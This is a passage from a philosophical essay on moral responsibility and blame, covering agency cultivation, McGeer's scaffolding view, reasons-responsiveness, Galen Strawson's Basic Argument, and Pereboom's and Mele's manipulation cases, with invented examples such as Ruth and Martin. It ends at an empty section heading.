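But this supports only a rule of thumb, which Ruth could set aside when she was sure that a reproach would backfire. Rawls called this the summary view of rules, because it treats them as summaries of earlier decisions about what was best. He contrasted it with the view that rules define a practice, and his example, like Quigley's, was baseball. No one could strike out without the rules of baseball, so a batter can't decide case by case whether to follow them while he is playing.

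Blame is probably not an action that a practice defines. Rawls himself thought that practices define relatively few actions in moral life, and that his account suits legal arguments better. Ruth could be angry with Martin and tell him so even if there were no rules about blame, so it makes sense for her to ask whether she should blame him.

A better reply is that the rules don't require Ruth to blame Martin. An umpire has to call the batter out, but Ruth can judge that Martin is blameworthy and say nothing. Jefferson allows for this, since she thinks it may make no sense for a particular person to hold a responsible agent to account on a particular occasion. This deals with most cases between colleagues, but it does not explain why someone should have to put up with blame that hurts him and does nobody any good. A defender of the practice could say that he benefits from living among people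 whom it has made more considerate. That may be a fair exchange for Martin, but it is a worse one for someone whom others blame readily and are reluctant to treat well.

### Biased and ineffective practices

Rules that would work well if applied accurately may work badly in practice. *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?* (Argetsinger and Vargas, 2022) reviews psychological research on how people actually assign responsibility. First impressions of someone's character are hard to shift, and stereotypes strongly influence them. People's estimates of how much control someone had also depend on whether they like that person, their own mood and how badly things turned out. How a story presents the facts can strengthen or weaken all these effects.

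They illustrate the problem with an invented character called Tara, who sees a headline about a repeat felon charged with shooting a shop assistant and hopes he will be locked up for good. In another version, she reads on and learns that a notoriously racist prosecutor secured the man's earlier conviction, and that the man says he was nowhere near the shop. She remembers an unpleasant rumour about the prosecutor and asks for her wife's opinion. She learns nothing from this about whether the man can recognise and respond to moral reasons. Some of it is a sensible way to find out whether he committed the shooting, but disliking the prosecutor is not evidence about his guilt either.

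Argetsinger and Vargas don't know whether such influences spoil 15% of everyday judgements or 85%, but they are confident that the share isn't trivial. They conclude that we can't call so much of ordinary practice mistaken unless our theory bases responsibility on something other than the practice itself. The agency cultivation model provides such a basis. It lets us criticise Tara's snap judgement, and any norms that encourage it, if they make people less sensitive to what matters morally. Jefferson likewise says that, where we can, we should abandon ways of blaming that don't foster moral agency. Rawls also denied that his argument favours existing practices. He thought a person could be as radical as she liked, as long as the target of her radicalism was the practice.

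In *The Epistemology of Moral Responsibility*, Argetsinger (2023) proposes a reform of this kind, called Powerful Restraint, under which people should refrain from blaming those with much less social power. Ruth could still reproach her colleague Martin, but the head of their department should hesitate to blame a new assistant. A general rule seems sensible because people who judge unfairly often don't realise it, so they can't be relied on to make exceptions only where they should.

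Since the rules of blame can be reformed, Martin's blameworthiness could depend on either the current rules or the rules we ought to have. The comparison with baseball obscures this choice, because in baseball the current rules decide who is out. The rules we ought to have are the better standard for blame. If a society's rules called for blaming poor people more harshly than rich people for the same act, it would be absurd to conclude that the poor were more blameworthy. On a theory based on effects, however, we can't be sure what rules we ought to have until we know which practice would work best.

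Vargas and Jefferson both need our practices, perhaps after some reform, to make people more responsive to moral considerations than the alternatives would. It is hard to find out whether they do. The experiments on peer punishment showed large effects on conduct in some places and none in others, and little sign of a lasting change in values. They also mostly compared punishment with no punishment, not with Pereboom's alternative of complaint without resentment. To justify resentment by its effects, Vargas and Jefferson would need evidence that anger teaches a wrongdoer something that a calm conversation would not.

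## How being held responsible builds the capacity to respond to reasons

Vargas and Jefferson justify blame partly on the grounds that it can make people more responsive to moral considerations. In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) explains in more detail how blame could have this effect. She holds that responding to moral reasons is a skill that people develop and maintain with the help of one another's expectations and reactions, which she calls scaffolding. If she is right, Ruth's reproach may not only change what Martin wants or expects but also help make him someone it is fair to reproach.

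### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act differently when the reasons differ. The best-known account of it is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, first published in 1998. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) hold that responsible people have guidance control over what they do, which means that their acts come from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. That the mechanism is the person's own is a separate condition, which depends on the mechanism's history.

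Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate Fischer and Ravizza's account with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. If it had cost $5 million and you had deliberated in the same way, you would presumably have seen the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if you would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, your deliberation would be very odd. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the reasons you would recognise form an understandable pattern, and that some of them be moral reasons. They ask much less of your ability to act on what you recognise. The same process need only lead you, in at least one possible situation, to see a sufficient reason to act otherwise and to act on it, because they think a process that can react to one such reason can react to any.

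A deterministic process can meet both requirements. Nora takes the last of the coffee whenever 10 minus half the harm to her flatmate is above zero. The harm was 8, so she took it. If he had been up all night and needed the coffee to drive safely, the harm might have been 30. Her score would then have been −5, and she would have left the coffee for him. The same rule would have led her to leave it for any harm above 20, which is an understandable pattern. Suppose she also admits that a harm of 15 is reason enough to leave the coffee. She would still take it, because her score would be 2.5, so she recognises more reasons than she acts on. None of this requires that she could have left the coffee given the actual harm and her actual concern for him. Her rule is only arithmetic, though, and a real person would also have to understand why a flatmate's loss counts against taking the coffee.

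Fischer and Ravizza's account doesn't require people to recognise every reason, which causes trouble in a case from Todd and Tognazzini. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that hurting Jessica or Brian is a reason not to slap them, and he can act on it, but he can't see your pain as a reason not to slap you. He seems to have guidance control, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognising reasons is too odd to be understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that it hurts her and that this matters.

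An attributionist such as Scanlon might blame Tony anyway, since the slap shows how little you matter to him. For those who think blame has to be fair, Todd and Tognazzini suggest requiring that the person be able to recognise the actual reason against what he is doing. But then anyone we blame for ignoring a reason must have had this ability and failed to use it, and it is hard to say what that means.

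### Does blame detect responsible agents or create them?

Strawson thought we could learn what makes someone a responsible agent by looking at how we hold people responsible. McGeer distinguishes two readings of this idea. On the conventionalist reading, being a responsible agent is like being fashionable. You can be wrong about whether white knee-socks go with tan shoes, but the people who set the fashion can't all be wrong, because their approval makes clothes fashionable. Similarly, a responsible agent is whoever meets the accepted norms for blame, whatever those norms are. Quigley's comparison with the rules of baseball is close to this view.

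On the realist reading, which McGeer calls the Indicative View, being responsible is more like being red. We notice red things only because of the kind of eyesight we have, but the property that makes them look red would exist without us. Everybody could be wrong about an object's colour, for example in misleading light. Similarly, our resentment may lead us to notice a real capacity in other people, probably the capacity to understand moral demands and live up to them. We can correct our practices as we learn more about that capacity.

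McGeer tests the conventionalist reading with animal trials. In sixteenth-century France, the lawyer Barthélemy Chassenée defended the rats of Autun against a charge of stealing grain. He won, but none of his arguments questioned whether rats were fit to stand trial. If the norms of the time really treated rats as fit targets of blame, a conventionalist has to say that the rats were responsible agents, and can add that we find this absurd only because we have absorbed different norms. McGeer admits that she can't refute the conventionalist without assuming what he denies. But few people will accept that a court's agreement could make a rat deserve punishment.

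### The hard problem

On the realist reading, Martin is responsible for breaking his promise only if he was able to respond to the promise. Compatibilists usually explain an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass has a structure that would make it shatter in many falls, though it may survive a particular one. Similarly, Martin's psychology might lead him to keep such promises in many situations like Thursday's, though it didn't on Thursday.

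McGeer asks what explains the exception. We accept that some chance factor saved the glass, but if a chance factor made Martin break his promise, he seems unlucky rather than blameworthy. Perhaps he was too lazy to think about Ruth. If he wasn't able to overcome his laziness, we are blaming him for something he couldn't help. If he was, we again have to explain why he didn't. A libertarian could end the regress by saying that Martin has a special power to choose either way, but McGeer doesn't believe in such powers. In a 2015 paper, she and Philip Pettit called this the hard problem of responsibility.

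A Strawsonian might object that there was no chance factor. Martin went to the match because he cared more about it than about his promise, and that is what Ruth resents. This is a good answer if blame requires only that someone showed disregard. It won't satisfy people who think, as McGeer does, that blame also requires the ability to do better, because they will ask whether Martin was able to care more.

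### Moral capacities as skills

McGeer thinks it is a mistake to look for this ability only in Martin's make-up at one moment. She starts from Gilbert Ryle's distinction between habits and skills. Someone acting from habit repeats what they did before, but someone exercising a skill adjusts what they do based on earlier attempts, because, in Ryle's words, "the agent is still learning".

People have to practise their skills to keep them, whereas a glass stays fragile without any effort. You can lose a language you spoke well as a child, though you will probably relearn it faster than you first learned it. Practice also requires feedback. A target shooter can see where the shots land, but a language learner needs other speakers, since correct usage depends on them and changes over time. McGeer thinks moral skill is like language, because people partly work out together how they ought to treat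 one another. Martin may know that promises matter but not whether Ruth would mind getting the budget at seven on Friday morning.

Reactive attitudes supply the feedback. When Ruth tells Martin that he let her down, she expects an answer. If he has no excuse, she wants him to admit that he ignored a good reason, regret it and commit to doing better. If he does, she may forgive him, which gives him more confidence that he can meet her expectations. Or he may be indignant, because he thought she had offered to check the budget herself if he was busy. They then have to settle what they owed each other, and either may learn from the argument.

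According to McGeer, responsible agents need only be susceptible to such reactions as a form of moral address. This excludes Campbell's dog. McGeer's condition is close to Jefferson's definition, but she applies it more broadly. A person who has never responded to blame still meets the condition unless there is good evidence of a psychological disorder, so the loan shark who stopped caring about his borrowers years ago would probably remain responsible. The dead can't respond to anyone, but McGeer thinks blame has acquired other functions, such as showing that the wrongdoer had this capacity and that the speaker will defend the norm he broke. This explains why it makes sense to condemn a dead tyrant, though the reason for blaming him is then quite different from Ruth's reason for blaming Martin.

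### Blame that helps to make itself true

Justifying blame by its role in building the capacity to respond to reasons seems circular, because people must already have that capacity before we can properly blame them. McGeer replies that people have it in degrees, and that we can strengthen it by treating them as though they had more of it. She calls such blame "proleptic", a term she takes from Bernard Williams.

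Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if they could come to see it through sound deliberation from what they already care about. This makes blame puzzling, because in blaming a man we usually imply that he had a reason to act otherwise, and perhaps nothing he cared about gave him one. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, reprinted in *Making Sense of Humanity* (1995), Williams pointed out that people often want the respect of those they respect. If Martin respects Ruth, learning what she expects of him gives him a reason to keep his promises. He may not have had this reason before, but "in a way it has now become true" that he does. *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame* (Tsai, 2017) also examines how our interest in others' respect helps blame to change our attitudes and behaviour.

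Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, worries that this is only peer pressure. Someone who admires the star quarterback has a reason to wear the school colours on game days, whether or not the quarterback's expectations make sense. Bagley compares this with a scene in the film *The Big Lebowski*, in which Walter Sobchak smashes a car to show a teenager what happens to people who steal from him and his friend. The admirer and the teenager both acquire a reason to avoid disapproval, but neither learns why anything is wrong. Similarly, if Martin said he would never have gone to the match had he known that Ruth would be so upset, she might feel insulted, because he would be responding to her mood rather than to her complaint that he broke a promise.

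Bagley thinks proleptic blame can do better than this if the person's values are partly unsettled. Martin might reason soundly from what he already cares about and conclude either that promises matter more than football or that they don't. If sound reasoning could lead him only to the first conclusion, Ruth would just need to help him think more clearly, without hostility. If it could lead him only to the second, he would be what Williams called a hard case, and appealing to him would be futile. When both conclusions are open to him, she has reason to confront him as vividly as she can and to be ready to oppose him if he refuses to listen. Determinism doesn't rule this out, since his circumstances, including her reproach, may settle a question that sound deliberation alone leaves open. Bagley's account gives anger a purpose that calm correction may not serve, but whether anger makes people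 more likely to reach the better conclusion is an empirical question.

McGeer and Pettit use a similar idea to answer the hard problem. As Holroyd explains in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, they draw a comparison to the immune system, which can fight diseases it has already encountered and also adapt to new ones. People can likewise respond to a reason indirectly, through their sensitivity to a real or imagined audience that might point it out. So when Ruth tells Martin that he could have kept his promise, she is telling him that he has the capacity to do so and urging him to use it, rather than making a claim about what would happen if Thursday evening were replayed exactly. Telling him this may help give him that capacity.

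### A first serious lie

To see how this might work over several years, imagine that Leah, who is fourteen, spends the £60 her father gave her for a school trip. When he asks about it, she says that her younger brother Sam must have taken it from her bag. Her father believes her and doesn't let Sam go to a friend's birthday party. Leah has told lies before, but nobody else has ever suffered for one.

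Leah knows that lying is wrong and would say so if asked. But when she lies to her father, she thinks only about how much trouble she will be in. A week later he finds out and angrily tells her that she let Sam be punished for something she did. She says that she panicked. He replies that this might explain the lie, but not the week of silence. She says that Sam is always taking her things, and he asks whether Sam took this. Leah realises that she wouldn't accept either excuse from anybody else. She apologises to Sam, who is still upset about the party, and after about a month her father trusts her with money again.

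At sixteen, she miscounts the till at her Saturday job and says nothing when the manager blames a new colleague. On the bus home she remembers Sam, feels ashamed, and rings the manager before anyone has accused her. Two years earlier, she needed her father to tell her what she had done to someone else, but now she can recognise it herself.

Every step of this could be determined, including her father's anger. He treated her as someone who could have told the truth, and this helped her become someone who would own up to a mistake. If he had only taken away her phone, she might have learned to lie more carefully, and if he had called her a born liar, she might have believed him. McGeer's theory makes it plausible that his response was better than these. But the example is invented, and shows only how such a response could work.

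### Did she deserve it at the time?

Leah benefited from the reproach, but that doesn't show that she deserved it for what she did at fourteen. She was able to learn from her father a week after the lie, but she may not have been able to respond to Sam's interests when she told it. McGeer and Pettit might reply that she could have imagined her father's reaction. But she didn't, and we can ask why not, just as we asked why Martin did not overcome his laziness. An imagined audience gives her a second way to notice the reason, but if neither way worked in her actual circumstances, the hard problem arises for both.

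Holroyd considers a similar objection and makes two replies. The first is that reproach and disappointment respond to the person's failure, and so differ from merely pointing out a reason in the hope that she will notice it next time. This is true of what Leah's father was doing, but it doesn't show that he was entitled to do it. The second is that if holding people responsible in such cases makes them more sensitive to moral reasons, a theory like Vargas's should count them as responsible. That may be an effective argument against Vargas, but it infers that Leah was responsible from the benefits of treating her as responsible, and the critics of Schlick and Smart rejected that inference.

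McGeer thinks philosophers have worried too much about how a particular act came about. They should ask instead whether people who can develop this skill deserve the encouragement and criticism they need to do so. She thinks they do, and that we fail to respect them as persons if we withhold it. But Leah deserves swimming lessons in much the same sense, and that doesn't depend on her having done something wrong. Pereboom could accept most of this, since he also wants to call wrongdoers to account in order to form their characters. McGeer herself thinks her theory undermines any rationale for retributive blame or punishment.

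### People whose communities taught them badly

Leah was lucky to have her father's help, and Holroyd discusses people who had less. Bert, a philosopher writing in the second half of the twentieth century, uses "he" for people in general, as does nearly everyone he reads. Only a few marginalised feminist thinkers object. Alfred, who is drawing up a shortlist for a philosophy job, has biases he is unaware of. He has chosen only white men and is sure they are the best candidates.

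On Vargas's theory, people can be responsible agents in one situation and not in another, as when Irene was too busy to notice a customer's fear. Holroyd takes this to imply that Bert and Alfred aren't responsible agents in these matters. Vargas has concluded the same about implicit bias, partly because few people yet know enough about it and partly because blaming people for it might make them hostile. On McGeer's theory, Bert and Alfred can be responsible, because other people could make them sensitive to the reasons they are missing.

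Holroyd prefers McGeer's theory and cites some evidence against Vargas's worry about hostility. In a 2006 study by Czopp and colleagues, people who faced a moral confrontation about bias expressed less of it later. Scaife and colleagues found that blame neither increased implicit bias nor reduced it significantly more than a neutral conversation did, but it strengthened people's stated intentions to change. These results count against the idea that blame usually backfires, but they give blame only a slight advantage over a neutral conversation, since people often fail to do what they intend.

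She also argues that our surroundings nearly always keep us from noticing some moral consideration, so on Vargas's theory we might hardly ever be responsible agents without qualification. He could avoid this by lowering the standard, but then circumstances would matter less than he says. I doubt this is a serious difficulty, because partial responsibility may be all we need.

 Even if Irene can't notice that a frightened customer needs help on a busy night, she can still be responsible for overcharging him.

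McGeer's theory has its own difficulty in specifying who counts as Bert's audience. His actual colleagues will never object to the pronouns he uses, so they can't help him. Holroyd suggests including critics Bert is unlikely to meet but could imagine. Bert is then responsible, but so is almost anyone who could learn from an ideal critic, and we learn little about what Bert could have managed on his own.

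Holroyd's more promising idea is that people can be responsible without being blameworthy. Other philosophers have proposed milder responses to people like Bert. Miranda Fricker suggests disappointment, and Michelle Moody-Adams "forgiving moralizing", which acknowledges how hard it is to question what everyone around you accepts. Holroyd thinks blaming Bert might require that he should have known better, whereas being disappointed in him might not. His readers could then tell him he has failed in something without pretending he had much chance of noticing it himself.

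A community can also use the language of improvement to do harm. Ciurria (2024), in *Reclaiming responsibility*, gives the example of Samuel Cartwright, an American doctor who invented a disease called drapetomania to explain why enslaved people wanted to escape. His cures included hard labour and whipping. Ciurria concludes that attempts to improve people morally should serve the higher aim of reducing oppression. McGeer allows people to challenge the norms that others apply to them, as Martin does in his indignant reply to Ruth, but such a challenge works only if the other person is willing to listen. Cartwright had a second diagnosis for enslaved people who disobeyed, so he could treat their protests as further symptoms.

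Bad scaffolding can be more ordinary than this. Suppose that Leah's classmate Owen has parents who laughed when he lied well and mocked him when he confessed. At fourteen, he tells the same lie as Leah. If he can still learn from an angry teacher, he is responsible on McGeer's theory, and the teacher has good reason to speak to him. Yet it seems unfair to blame him as much as Leah, who had years of help in seeing what lies do to people. McGeer could say that Owen's moral skill is less developed, and that the teacher should therefore explain more and blame less. But Owen may learn just as quickly as Leah once someone teaches him, so his capacity to benefit from reproach can't explain why equal blame seems unfair. It seems to matter that his parents gave him the values he acted on, and that he had no say in it.

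## Whether responsibility requires control over the source of one's values

Owen didn't choose to have parents who taught him to admire a good lie. Leah didn't choose to have a father who cared about honesty either, and Martin didn't choose the upbringing that left him keener on football than on keeping promises. If the source of Owen's values makes him less blameworthy, the source of everyone else's may do the same, and some critics of the influence theories think it does. They accept that praise and blame can change what people value, and may even help them respond to moral reasons. But they deny that anybody deserves blame for acting on values whose source was outside their control.

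### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is about what is up to us. Applied to Martin, it goes as follows:

1. If determinism is true, Martin's going to the match follows from the state of the world a century ago together with the laws of nature.
2. The state of the world a century ago was not up to Martin.
3. The laws of nature are not up to him either.
4. If certain facts are not up to someone, nothing that follows from them is up to him.
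5. So if determinism is true, it was not up to Martin whether he went to the match.

Compatibilists often reject the fourth premise. Martin's decision affected whether he went to the match, but no decision of his could affect the distant past or the laws of nature. If "up to him" just means "affected by his decisions", the first three premises are true and the conclusion is false. Incompatibilists reply, as Campbell did to Moore, that we also need to know whether Martin could have decided differently.

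Some philosophers think people can be responsible even when they have no alternative. Suppose a neuroscientist had secretly put a device in Martin's brain that would have made him choose the match if he had shown any sign of deciding to stay at his desk. He showed none, so the device did nothing. He couldn't have stayed, yet he seems just as blameworthy as he would without the device. Harry Frankfurt introduced such examples in 1969.

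As Gregg Caruso explains in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, critics object that the missing sign either settles what the person will do, in which case the example assumes determinism, or leaves him able to choose otherwise. In an example Pereboom designed to avoid both problems, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could refrain only if he first paid more attention to moral reasons, and that attention would trigger the device. He is free to pay attention at any moment, so nothing determines that he won't, but he doesn't know that doing so would clear him of blame. Pereboom concludes that responsibility depends mainly on where an action comes from, not on whether the agent had an alternative.

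### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives an argument about the source of our actions that does not depend on determinism. He is P. F. Strawson's son, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of his father's. In outline, what he calls the Basic Argument is this:

1. You do what you do because of the way you are.
2. So you are truly responsible for your actions only if you are also truly responsible for the features of your mind that led to them.
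3. For that, you must have intentionally given yourself those features.
4. To do that, you must already have had preferences or values that guided your choice, and you must have been truly responsible for those too.
5. So you must have chosen those earlier values in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

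Suppose Martin resolved at nineteen to stop letting work spoil his evenings, and succeeded. He made that resolution because he admired an uncle who enjoyed life and pitied his father, who didn't. If he had chosen those feelings too, he would have needed earlier preferences to guide that choice. If we keep tracing his choices back, we eventually reach a small child who did not choose what he cared about.

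Mill pointed out that a man's wish to be different can help to form his character, and Galen Strawson agrees that people can change themselves. But how they try to change and how far they succeed depend on what they are already like. Chance would not make them more deserving either. If a random event in Martin's brain had made him more conscientious, he would just have been lucky.

An obvious objection to requiring control over the source of one's values is that no agent could have it, in a deterministic world or any other. Compatibilists may add that responsibility doesn't require it. On their view, a normal, self-aware adult who acts without compulsion is responsible, and only philosophers would ask for more. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, a later paper, Galen Strawson accepts that people can be fully responsible in this compatibilist sense. But he thinks that the impossibility of such control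 is his conclusion, not an objection to it. We can understand the requirement and see that nobody could meet it, just as we know there are no round squares because we understand what one would have to be.

Strawson also denies that philosophers invented the demand for self-creation. Kant held that a man must make himself good or evil, since otherwise he could not be responsible for being either. John Patten, a British education minister, thought it self-evident that each of us chooses as we grow up whether to be good or bad. By 1994, only two of Strawson's students had rejected the argument in fifteen years, though students may be inclined to agree with their teacher. Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some parts of common sense support the demand and others contradict it, so common sense can't establish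 it.

The second premise is false for many judgements about people. A woman can be generous without having made herself generous, just as Hobart's tree bears its apples although it did not make itself a tree. The premise is more plausible when the judgement is that someone ought to suffer, because then we have to ask whether the suffering would be fair.

Galen Strawson describes true responsibility as the kind that would make it intelligible for eternal torment in hell to be a just punishment. Someone could deny that anyone deserves that and still think Martin deserves a few sharp words. But Strawson also says, more plainly, that people have this responsibility only if punishing or rewarding them can be fair without any practical justification. That is close to basic desert, and if no one has it, Martin may not deserve even the sharp words.

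### Robert Harris

The Basic Argument applies to everyone equally, but people tend to find it persuasive in extreme cases. Gary Watson discussed one in a 1987 essay on P. F. Strawson's theory. In San Diego in 1978, Robert Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys dead and later ate their unfinished hamburgers. Watson then described how Harris's father had beaten him savagely as a child, and how his mother had rejected him when he tried to get close to her.

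After learning this, Watson still felt horror at the murders, but he also felt sympathy, because Harris now seemed to be a victim as well as a murderer. It also raised the uncomfortable thought that other people might have become just as cruel if they had grown up as Harris did.

There are two ways to explain this effect on our judgement. Perhaps the abuse left Harris less able to understand or care about other people's claims on him. In that case, a compatibilist can blame him less because his capacities were damaged, as they would anyone else. Or perhaps Harris understood perfectly well what he was doing, and we are troubled because he never chose the childhood that made him willing to do it. But then it is hard to limit the sympathy to people like him, since children in loving families don't choose their childhoods either.

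### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom tries to show that an ordinary determined person is no more responsible than someone others have manipulated. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage and meets the leading compatibilist conditions for responsibility. He acts in character, approves of the desire he acts on and could have resisted it. His deliberation is reasons-responsive, and he can usually regulate his conduct by moral reasons.

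In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about what to do. This makes his reasoning more selfish, which they know will lead him to decide to kill White. He would not have killed her without their interference.

In Case 2, the neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly often, intending that he would eventually make this decision.

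In Case 3, Plum's community trained him to reason in the same way, before he was old enough to prevent or change the training.

In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. Nobody plans the murder, but earlier causes lead him to the same reasoning and decision.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no change from one case to the next could make Plum responsible. It should not matter, for example, whether the neuroscientists interfered a few seconds before the decision or forty years before it. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for why Plum is not responsible is that factors beyond his control determine his decision in all four cases. He adds that replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that had come into existence by accident would make no difference.

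In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom uses invented numbers to show that the button in Case 1 does not create an irresistible urge. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of extra selfishness are just enough to guarantee that Plum murders White, and they supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, the murder would have required 16 units, and he would have spared White. Pereboom also stipulates that the equipment can't produce more than 15 units, in case readers assume that the neuroscientists would have overcome any resistance.

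An argument made of small steps can mislead because small differences add up. If responsibility comes in degrees, Plum might be slightly more responsible in each case than in the one before. But a compatibilist who says so has to explain what increases at each step. Plum's openness to influence might be the same in all four cases, so it can't be the explanation. On Jefferson's definition, Plum could be responsible in every case if other people could develop his moral agency by holding him responsible.

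### Ernie and Sweet Sally

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares two examples by Alfred Mele that show why the timing of manipulation may matter.

Sweet Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. She would never consider seriously hurting someone. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing, but leave her memories intact. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon. Chuck has killed someone too, but when he was young he had mixed feelings about his cruelty and freely set out to get rid of his misgivings. Sally and Chuck now have much the same values and abilities, yet many people would blame Chuck and not Sally.

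In Ernie's case, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe, so she can work out which fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that egg, and Ernie develops from it without any sudden change. Thirty years later, after deliberating rationally, he does what she foresaw.

Many people think Ernie isn't responsible either, but his case is less clear than Sally's. If the same egg had formed in the usual way, he would have had the same childhood and friends, and made the same decisions for the same reasons, so Diana's intention seems to have made no difference to him. Yet he had no more control over her plan than Sally had over the psychologists.

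The same problem arises for praise. *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) discusses a case from Matt King in which a university dean wants Beth, a talented but unenthusiastic philosopher, to work harder. The dean has neuroscientists replace Beth's values with those of Ann, her most devoted colleague. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses doing so, but she seems to deserve no credit, at least at first.

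### The hard line

Michael McKenna divides replies to manipulation arguments into two types. Hard-line replies accept that a manipulated person can be responsible. Soft-line replies deny this and try to find a relevant difference between manipulated people and everyone else.

McKenna's hard-line reply reverses Pereboom's argument by starting from Case 4. McKenna argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 and, if there is no relevant difference between the cases, none in Case 1 either. Pereboom replies that an open-minded person should still be looking for considerations that would settle the matter, and Case 1 may be one. But he admits that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuition about Case 1 is not being irrational. His argument can therefore be no stronger than our confidence that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, when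 the neuroscientists press the button.

Hard-liners give reasons to be less confident in our intuitions about manipulation. We may be so angry with the manipulators that we overlook the person they manipulated, and our intuitions developed in ordinary life, where nobody replaces anyone's values overnight. Some new parents and religious converts do report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and McKenna thinks such cases are the closest real-life support for the hard line. But new parents usually keep many of their old values and can judge the change by them, which Sally couldn't do.

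McKenna has also suggested that people like Sally are responsible for what they do after the change, but for fewer things than other people are. Chuck would be responsible for the murder he committed and for the character that led to it, while Sally would be responsible only for the murder she committed. Other hard-liners would blame her less for the murder itself. Patrick Todd uses this concession to argue against compatibilism. He argues that if Diana's design makes Ernie less blameworthy, and determined people are no different from Ernie in any way that matters, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. Some compatibilists reply that they can accept this, since people with reduced responsibility are still responsible.

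The hard-line view, that people can be responsible even if someone else gave them their values, is easier to believe about Ernie, who has had thirty years to live with his values and revise them, than about Sally on her first afternoon with hers.

### The soft line and bypassing

One proposed difference between Sally's history and an ordinary person's is that psychologists changed her values. William Lycan suggested that we object to such cases because the victim is another person's puppet. Matheson replies that a condition against covert control looks ad hoc unless there is some independent reason for it. The proposal also fails to explain similar cases without psychologists. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm changed her values in the night. Natalie also kills her neighbour, and she can hardly be responsible if Sally isn't.

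Another answer is that Sally acquired her new values in a way that bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and revise what she cares about. A storm can bypass these capacities just as a psychologist can. But bypassing can't be enough to excuse people, because everyday influences probably bypass these capacities all the time. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has committed himself to six months without snacks. About once a day, someone flashes subliminal messages that give him a resistible urge to eat, and he gives in about 5% of the time. It would be odd to excuse him on those occasions but not when he gives in to an ordinary craving.

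Mele's condition, as De Marco (2022) presents it in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, is therefore much narrower. It excuses someone only if three things are true. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. Then, very recently and without her consent, bypassing suddenly and radically transformed them. She is now either unable to act otherwise, in the sense in which Luther said he could do no other, or able to only because of values that the transformation gave her. Sally meets all three conditions, but Carl doesn't.

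Xiaofei Liu objected to such views with a case called Machine Induction. Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals give him his character and prompt particular thoughts, but he reasons like an ordinary person, and eventually he kills White. Liu argued that if Plum isn't responsible because the signals bypassed his capacities, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible, and that if he is responsible, believers in bypassing have adopted the hard line.

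De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly overturn values he has held for years, he is in Sally's position and Mele's condition excuses him. Determinism doesn't imply that the rest of us have been transformed in this way. If the signals have been one influence on him since childhood, alongside his own earlier thoughts, there is much less reason to excuse him. This is a good answer to the objection, but it means that bypassing excuses people only when their values change suddenly. It can't excuse Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

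John Martin Fischer similarly holds that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the neuroscientists act only at the start of his life, but not in Case 1, where the reasoning process they influence is not really his own. Pereboom answers that disappointing news or a bad smell can also make people behave worse, and nobody thinks their reasoning then belongs to someone else. But the more the neuroscientists' button resembles these ordinary influences, the less obvious it is that its effect excuses Plum for murder.

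Buckareff (2025) gives a stronger soft-line reply in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all in Case 1. He compares the case with an example of Christopher Peacocke's, in which a man moves exactly as he intended, but only because a neurophysiologist reads his intentions and chooses to produce those movements. The comparison is open to question, since the button changes how Plum reasons, whereas the neurophysiologist carries out the man's existing intention. Even if it holds, Pereboom could start from Case 2, because Buckareff's argument concerns only direct manipulation.

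Something other than determinism may excuse Sally. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman who undergoes the same overnight change in a world that is not deterministic. Until the last moment, she might kill either of two neighbours or pass out. She kills one of them, and still doesn't seem responsible. In *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Cyr argues that manipulation threatens all libertarian accounts of responsibility too. So Sally's case is good evidence that sudden changes of values can excuse people, but weak evidence that determinism does.

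### Education, conditioning and manipulation

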